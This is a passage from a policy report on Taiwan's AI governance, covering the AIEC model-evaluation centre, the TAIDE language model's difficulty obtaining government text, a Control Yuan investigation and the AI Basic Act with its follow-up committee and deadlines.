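Companies already use AIEC's results in their marketing. APMIC, a Taiwanese developer, announced that its ACE-1 model ranked in the top five overall and first on Taiwan values in results AIEC published on 6 May 2026 (Wang, *APMIC's Traditional Chinese model ACE-1 ranks in global top 5*). In September an APMIC model ranked between fifth and 20th. AIEC keeps adding models, so a ranking can soon go out of date.

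Saying that a model passed a test is a stronger claim than saying where it ranked. mashdigi's *APMIC ACE-1-24B passed the AIEC trustworthy test certification* presents an APMIC model as one of Taiwan's first "trustworthy" models in Traditional Chinese. If AIEC used the basic tests from the draft guidelines, a pass would mean that the model did well enough on five criteria, with particular settings and on the day of the test. It would not cover the other five criteria, or a product that another company later built on the model with its own instructions and data. According to the draft guidelines, a product may behave differently in real use than in a controlled test.

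MODA seems never to have finalised the guidelines. The copy on its website is dated March 2024 and marked as a draft. AIEC has since gone beyond that text, which does not include the exam questions or the values test. Without a final version, it is harder for buyers to know which standard a product has met.

### Laboratories and foreign partners

At the launch, MODA planned to set up verification bodies and testing laboratories in 2024. To separate the work, a laboratory would test the product and a verification body would judge the evidence. Under the draft guidelines, the developer can also supply that evidence, which weakens the separation.

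It is unclear how much of this system exists. An unofficial online guide, *台灣AIEC評測中心42款模型實測指南* (2026), names ITRI's measurement centre as the first approved laboratory and the cybersecurity institute as the body that issues certificates. The guide is unreliable, because it gives a 2024 date for results that include GPT-5, a model from 2025. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' April 2026 report calls AIEC a third-party testing service and mentions no accredited AI laboratory, although it does describe the country's first chip security laboratory and that laboratory's application for accreditation. If the guide is correct about ITRI, the institute that helped write the tests also carries them out, which makes the system less independent than the ministry intended.

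AIEC also planned to test more than text. Timmy Lin described work on tests for image recognition, sound, image generation and models that combine several kinds of data, and on helping private companies open laboratories. The published rankings still cover only language models.

The links abroad began with visits. In March 2024, MODA and ITRI staff visited the Alan Turing Institute, the British Standards Institution and the National Physical Laboratory, which maintains Britain's measurement standards. *赴英國參訪國家量測基準中心（NPL）討論AI 評測合作議題及參與「Big Data and AI World 2024」研討會參訪交流報告* (林 and 鍾, 2024) reports a good deal of interest in Taiwan's tests and data. The delegation suggested that the two sides might check each other's results. It came home with an invitation to an online workshop and offers to keep talking, but no agreement.

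Two years later, MODA named French and American partners. AIEC and LNE, France's national testing laboratory, have studied how well AI understands dialects and proverbs, and they plan to publish the results together. AIEC plans to try out UL 3115, a verification scheme, in Taiwan during 2026 with UL Solutions, an American safety-testing company. MODA also named NIST, the US standards agency, but described no joint project with it.

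The UL project comes closest to what the second plan asked for. If it works, a Taiwanese company could have its product checked in Taiwan under a scheme that foreign buyers already know. The research with LNE may improve the tests but would not by itself get a Taiwanese certificate accepted in France. MODA's guidelines rely heavily on the EU's risk levels and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, but no foreign body is yet known to accept an AIEC pass in place of its own tests.

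### New duties under the AI Basic Act

The *Artificial Intelligence Basic Act* gave this work a legal basis. It directs the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) to produce a framework for classifying AI risks and to provide tools or methods for evaluating AI. Ministries responsible for particular sectors are to use the framework when they write their own rules.

MODA's risk classification framework took effect on 7 July 2026. It sorts 20 types of risk into three classes: flaws in the AI system, problems in how people use it, and harm to society or the environment, 中央社 reported. *Day 4｜MODA 風險分類框架 × GCP 原生控制對照* (Fngi, 2026), a software developer's blog post, describes the framework as a checklist and lists the types, which range from security holes and bias to overreliance on AI, unauthorised actions by AI agents and the concentration of power.

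This approach differs from the draft guidelines, which put each product on one of four levels. According to Fngi, a deputy digital minister has stressed that Taiwan chose to classify risks rather than grade them as the EU does. Under the guidelines, the hiring model is high-risk, and MODA recommends testing it. Under the framework, officials would note that it could discriminate, that managers might rely on it too much and that it could worsen inequality, and then decide what rules it needs, if any.

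The framework is more flexible, and it covers harms that no test of a single product could detect. But a company can't tell from it whether its product needs testing. MODA has not explained how the four levels in the draft fit with the new framework, so a developer could reasonably be unsure whether to follow the draft or the framework.

AIEC's role is to support the other ministries. It can advise them on setting up evaluations, run tests for them and suggest methods for areas such as children's safety, gender equality and human rights. The three impact assessments MODA carried out for the legislature point to deepfakes as a priority. Experts ranked them among the top three risks in all three, 中央社 reported in July 2026. The basic tests would be little help with deepfakes because they were designed for models that produce text.

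The next tests will probably be for particular professions. Officials from the justice and education ministries and the financial regulator joined MODA at the September announcement. MODA wants ministries to supply the rules and expert knowledge for new test questions. Taiwanese companies are already building specialised models for law, finance, education and medicine. These fields do not include recruitment, one of the high-risk uses in the 2024 draft.

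## Coordination, data governance and law

MODA can run most of the evaluation work itself, but other parts of the plan need several ministries to act together. Opening up government text for AI training, for example, depends on every agency that holds such text. The plan assigned steering to a national AI task force, supported by expert advisers and an NSTC office.

### The task force and its advisers

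According to 邱, the task force was to plan national AI policy, coordinate the ministries' AI projects and budgets, and monitor their progress. The advisers were to be well-known AI experts from companies, universities and research institutes in Taiwan and abroad.

There is little sign that the task force did this. 邱 describes its duties but mentions no meetings, members or decisions. In 2025 the Control Yuan published an investigation into the government's support for language models, which listed the cabinet bodies responsible for AI and data but did not include the task force. The task force could have met privately, but if it had coordinated AI budgets, it should have come up when investigators questioned the NSTC and MODA. There is also no known public review of progress across the whole plan, as MODA's yearly evaluations cover only its own programmes.

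Other bodies did some of the same work. The Executive Yuan already had a Smart Nation task force for 2021 to 2025, and MODA led two of its four working groups. At its meetings in June 2023 and January 2024, industry member Chien Lee-feng warned of a shortage of Traditional Chinese text for training AI. MODA's Digital Economy Development Advisory Council also discussed AI data governance at its second meeting, according to the ministry's *Public‑Private Collaboration to Foster Trustworthy AI Governance and Development*.

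The government therefore had expert advice, but nobody was clearly responsible for acting on it. Chien told a conference in October 2024 that everybody in Taiwan was discussing data but nobody considered it their job.

### The law coordination meeting

The Executive Yuan set up a separate meeting in April 2023 to coordinate digital law. Three ministers without portfolio, who sit in the cabinet and oversee policy across ministries, chair it. It has three working groups:

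| Working group | Lead agency |
|---|---|
| Personal data protection | Preparatory office of the Personal Data Protection Commission |
| Law on data innovation | MODA |
| AI law | NSTC |

The AI law group follows foreign legislation, proposes a legal framework for Taiwan and checks that the ministries' rules agree with each other.

This meeting is better documented than the task force. It first met on 24 April 2023, when it asked ministries to review all their AI issues, policies and rules. In May 2024 it told four ministries to adapt their rules first. The economic ministry was to cover intellectual property, the labour ministry workers' rights, the transport ministry self-driving vehicles and the health ministry medical devices.

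Agencies also issued guidelines, mostly meant as a reference, while they waited for a general AI law. In October 2023 the cabinet published guidelines on how government bodies should use generative AI. The financial regulator set out core principles for banks and other financial firms the same month, and more detailed guidelines in June 2024. In January 2024 the transport ministry drafted safety guidance for trials of self-driving buses.

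The meeting did less about data. In August 2023 it asked MODA to send the National Development Council its comments on sharing data between agencies. In September 2024 it asked MODA to report on the unfinished data bill, AI evaluation tools and risk framework at the AI law group's next session. The Control Yuan thought this supervision was too weak for such an urgent problem. It also found that the data law group seemed to overlap with the Smart Nation task force's digital governance group. MODA led both groups, so it could have resolved much of the overlap itself.

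### TAIDE's search for text

The NSTC began developing TAIDE, the Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine, in April 2023. It is a Traditional Chinese language model mainly used for translating between English and Chinese, writing articles and letters, and summarising. The NSTC wanted a Taiwanese model because foreign models learn mainly from English, and the Chinese text they learn from is mostly in the simplified characters used in China. It estimated that Traditional Chinese made up less than 0.1% of the training data in OpenAI's models.

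In October 2023, Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, took a test model offline after it gave controversial answers. The model had been trained partly on Chinese datasets. The Control Yuan then investigated whether the government was giving developers enough help with text, computing power and evaluation.

It found that TAIDE had used only 58 datasets from the public sector, 13 of which were government periodicals. Only two of the 58, a finance ministry glossary and a list of tourist attractions in Tainan, were complete on the government's open data platform. The rest were missing from the platform or appeared there only as a title, a link or part of the content. The TAIDE team had to approach agencies one by one.

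After a meeting in August 2023, MODA gave the team about 1,692 datasets, but the team used none of them. MODA did not know this, and the NSTC had not given it any useful feedback. The team probably didn't use the datasets because they were the wrong kind of data. The platform lists over 50,000 datasets, but most are statistics or lists, while a language model needs long passages of text to learn how people in Taiwan write.

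Government websites have more suitable text, but the team often could not tell whether it was allowed to copy it. MODA offers agencies four standard licences for their websites. The team focused on the least restrictive, CC0, which lets anyone reuse the material without payment or conditions. Only four of 186 agency websites had adopted it. Three belonged to MODA and its agencies, and the fourth to Yunlin County.

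The 2% figure understates how open the websites are. Two of the other licences, CC BY and CC BY-SA, also allow reuse if the user credits the source and, under CC BY-SA, shares adapted versions on the same terms. But these conditions are awkward for a developer that combines text from thousands of sources. A licence also doesn't help if the agency never owned the rights. The TAIDE team found that some agencies' contracts with their web designers covered only public display, so those agencies could not let anybody else copy the text or pictures.

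Money was another obstacle. The Central News Agency, which the investigators counted as part of the public sector, asked TAIDE to pay for its articles, while the private news site ETtoday offered its own for free. Pictures were even harder to get, and the team spent about four months negotiating a small purchase.

### The Control Yuan's verdict

The Control Yuan found both the Executive Yuan and MODA at fault. It argued mainly that the government had known about the problem for years. The first plan, from 2018, had already said that Taiwan's open data were too limited in quantity and quality, and that legal restrictions made it hard to collect enough for AI. Data governance had been among MODA's legal duties from the start, but in February 2025 the ministry was still drafting its data bill.

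MODA replied that the platform was meant to list agencies' data in one place for general use, not to meet TAIDE's needs, and that it did not collect or process datasets to order. The agencies keep the data on their own systems. MODA offered to keep talking to the NSTC if the council needed anything more specific.

This description of the platform is fair, but it does not fully excuse the ministry. Under the existing rules, MODA was supposed to open as much government data as possible, respond to requests from outside government and refer legal problems between ministries to a cabinet advisory group headed by the digital minister. Without changing the platform, MODA could have asked TAIDE what data it needed and pressed the agencies that held it. The NSTC is also partly to blame, because it ran TAIDE and never told MODA why the 1,692 datasets were no use.

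Experts disagreed about how much a new law would help. Liu Ching-yi, a legal scholar at Academia Sinica, told the investigators that open data had no proper legal basis in Taiwan. The existing law on government information lets citizens scrutinise the government and was not designed to supply data. *「主權AI」合法利用著作之精進可能* (章, 2025) puts more weight on using existing arrangements well, including the central collection of government publications. It argues that the government needs to solve its own data problems before it can persuade private owners to take part. The TAIDE case supports both views, because better coordination would have helped with text the agencies owned but not with text their contractors owned.

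Copyright is an even harder problem. In June 2023 Taiwan's intellectual property office said that copying protected works to train a model requires permission unless it counts as fair use, which the courts decide case by case. The office wanted to see how other countries' laws developed, because copyright rules depend heavily on international agreement. Japan already has a broad exception that may cover AI training, but the law in the United States and the European Union was less settled. Liu objected that developers in those countries were building models without waiting for the courts to rule, so Taiwan would fall behind if it waited. 章 suggested a compromise to the office that would let developers use works without permission but require them to pay the owners.

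The investigators also worried about whether anybody would use TAIDE. In the NSTC's comparison, a TAIDE model with 8 billion parameters did almost as well on TAIDE's five tasks as Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion. Universities have used TAIDE to build tools that search agricultural research and others that speak Taiwanese and Hakka. But the project's full-time engineers fell from six in its first phase to two in its second, and its part-time staff from 32 to 22. Commercial AI services come ready to use with office software and cloud storage, and organisations rarely switch once they have adopted one. The NSTC answered that TAIDE was not meant to compete with commercial services.

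The investigation's brief included evaluation, but its four findings cover only data, copyright, the use of TAIDE, and computing and electricity. They therefore do not show whether MODA's evaluation work was going well or badly.

### After the investigation

The Control Yuan closed the case on 14 April 2026. According to its summary of the results, the investigation led to a Taiwan Sovereign AI Training Corpus, a shared collection of text with more than 1.2 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The summary dates this figure to April 2025, the month of the investigation report, so the year may be a misprint for 2026. MODA also issued guidelines on managing data, and the NSTC built a cloud service for developing language models.

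Using the corpus is better than approaching agencies one by one. But the corpus is small compared with the trillions of tokens developers use to train large models, so it should be more useful for adapting an existing model to Taiwan than for building one from scratch.

The Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) was still looking for more text in March 2026, when it held a meeting to ask local governments for contributions. Its briefing for the meeting describes a website where agencies can contribute text and developers can apply to use it. MODA wanted coherent passages that people had written and checked, such as government publications and research reports, which suit language models much better than the statistics on the open data platform. The briefing also lists problems that investigators had found, including unclear copyright rules and agencies and companies that saw little reason to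 share their text.

The data innovation bill is meant to deal with part of this. Lin Yi-jing, then a deputy digital minister, told the investigators in December 2024 that it would let agencies provide data to the public free of charge, protect civil servants from liability for doing so and create a sandbox for research. These measures could help if officials hold back data because they fear breaking the law, but they would do less if officials have other priorities, because the bill has no penalties. The Control Yuan concluded that the government would still have to push agencies to release their data. The bill was still with the Executive Yuan when the case closed, more than a year after the investigators criticised MODA for its slow progress.

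### The AI Basic Act

Taiwan's general AI law also took longer than planned. In June 2023 the government promised a draft that September, as AI Taiwan reported. The NSTC published one on 15 July 2024, ten months late, and took comments until 13 September. The cabinet approved the bill on 28 August 2025, according to 王, and the legislature passed it on 23 December. It took effect on 14 January 2026.

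The AI Basic Act defines AI as a system that can operate autonomously and uses machine learning and algorithms to turn inputs into predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. It sets out seven principles for the government to follow when it promotes AI:

- Sustainable development and well-being: the government should consider social fairness and the environment, and provide education and training so that people can adapt to AI.
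- Human autonomy: AI should respect basic rights and democratic values, and allow human oversight.
- Privacy and data governance: developers should use as little personal data as possible, while the government promotes the reuse of data that are not sensitive.
- Security and safety: AI systems should have safeguards against threats and attacks.
- Transparency and explainability.
- Fairness and non-discrimination.
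- Accountability.

The NSTC's 2024 draft had nearly the same seven principles, so the long debate barely changed the law's basic approach. The third principle is the most relevant to TAIDE's problem because it supports opening up government text. But it does not specify who owns the text or which agency must release it, and two months after the Act took effect, MODA still described the copyright rules as unclear.

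The NSTC is the central authority for the Act, and city and county governments are the local authorities. Each ministry handles its own field, so the health ministry would deal with an AI system that reads medical scans and the financial regulator with one that approves loans. This division of work is close to the one in the second plan, but it now has a legal basis.

The seven principles guide the government, and companies cannot be fined for breaking them. Other laws apply to matters the Act does not cover. For example, a company that leaks personal data can still face penalties under privacy law. Any new AI-specific penalties would most likely come from the laws that ministries write for their own fields.

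The main weakness of this approach is that a company can't learn its duties from the principles alone. A bank that wants to use AI to approve loans would learn from the Act that AI should be fair, but not how to measure fairness or how large a difference between groups is acceptable. The government says more specific laws will follow. Chen Ping-yu, an NSTC deputy minister, told the Control Yuan while the Act was still a draft that the council hoped it would lead agencies to write them. Leaving the details to ministries makes sense for a technology with so many uses, but the Act will achieve little if they are slow.

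In January 2025, 邱 recommended that Taiwan pass an AI law soon and prepare its companies for the EU's AI Act, which allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide revenue. Taiwanese companies that sell AI in Europe may therefore have stricter duties there than at home.

Most of the specific rules are not due until 2028. 謝 (2026) reports in *AI「降速」聲浪！政院：AI發展與應用仍是全球重要趨勢* that the government plans to set up risk management and data governance for AI within two years of the Act's passage. Another NSTC deputy minister gave this timetable in September 2026, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development of the most advanced models. The cabinet responded that AI was still a major global trend and that Taiwan would keep building infrastructure for it. Its spokeswoman, Michelle Lee, cited the seven principles to show that the government also took governance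 seriously.

### The new committee and national guidelines

On 21 May 2026 the Executive Yuan announced a National AI Strategy Special Committee to oversee AI policy and carry out the Act. Its role is similar to the one the second plan gave the national AI task force, but the committee has clearly started work. Premier Cho Jung-tai chaired its first meeting on 23 June, and the premier's role gives it more authority over the ministries than the NSTC has.

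The first meeting dealt with sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country can develop and control itself. 中央社 reported that the committee wants to base it on local data and democratic values, and chose education, medicine, finance and justice for the first demonstrations. Two members, Taipei mayor Chiang Wan-an and Taichung mayor Lu Shiow-yen, did not attend, according to NOWnews's *卓榮泰主持國家AI戰略委員會首次會議 成員蔣萬安、盧秀燕都缺席* (2026). Missing one meeting is weak evidence of whether they support the policy, but the committee will need local governments, which have duties under the Act and whose text MODA wants for the training corpus.

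Cho also set deadlines, which Chung (2026), in *Executive Yuan announces new AI committee*, lists:

| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| July 2026 | Government agencies at all levels assess the risks of their own use of AI |
| Within a year of the announcement | Agencies adopt internal control rules |
| Before January 2028 | Ministries introduce measures to manage AI risks in the industries they oversee |

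MODA's risk classification framework took effect only on 7 July, so agencies had less than four weeks to use it before the first deadline, even if they had until the end of the month. Some agencies probably assessed their risks without it, or finished late. It is unclear how many met the deadline, or whether anyone checked the quality of the assessments.

The NSTC is to write national AI development guidelines for the committee to review. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan to establish national AI strategy committee* (2026) calls them the country's first AI development blueprint. Since Taiwan has had two AI action plans, this probably means the first under the new Act. The guidelines could replace the second plan when it ends in December 2026, but the government has not clearly said they will.

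Other programmes are also possible successors. In January 2025, 邱 listed a digital programme for 2026 to 2030 that the Ministry of Digital Affairs (數位發展部, MODA) was still drafting. In its work plan for 2027, MODA lists Smart Nation 2.0 among its guiding policies, but the list again omits the second action plan and includes no third. The national guidelines could bring these programmes together, but only if they give ministries specific tasks and budgets, as an action plan does.
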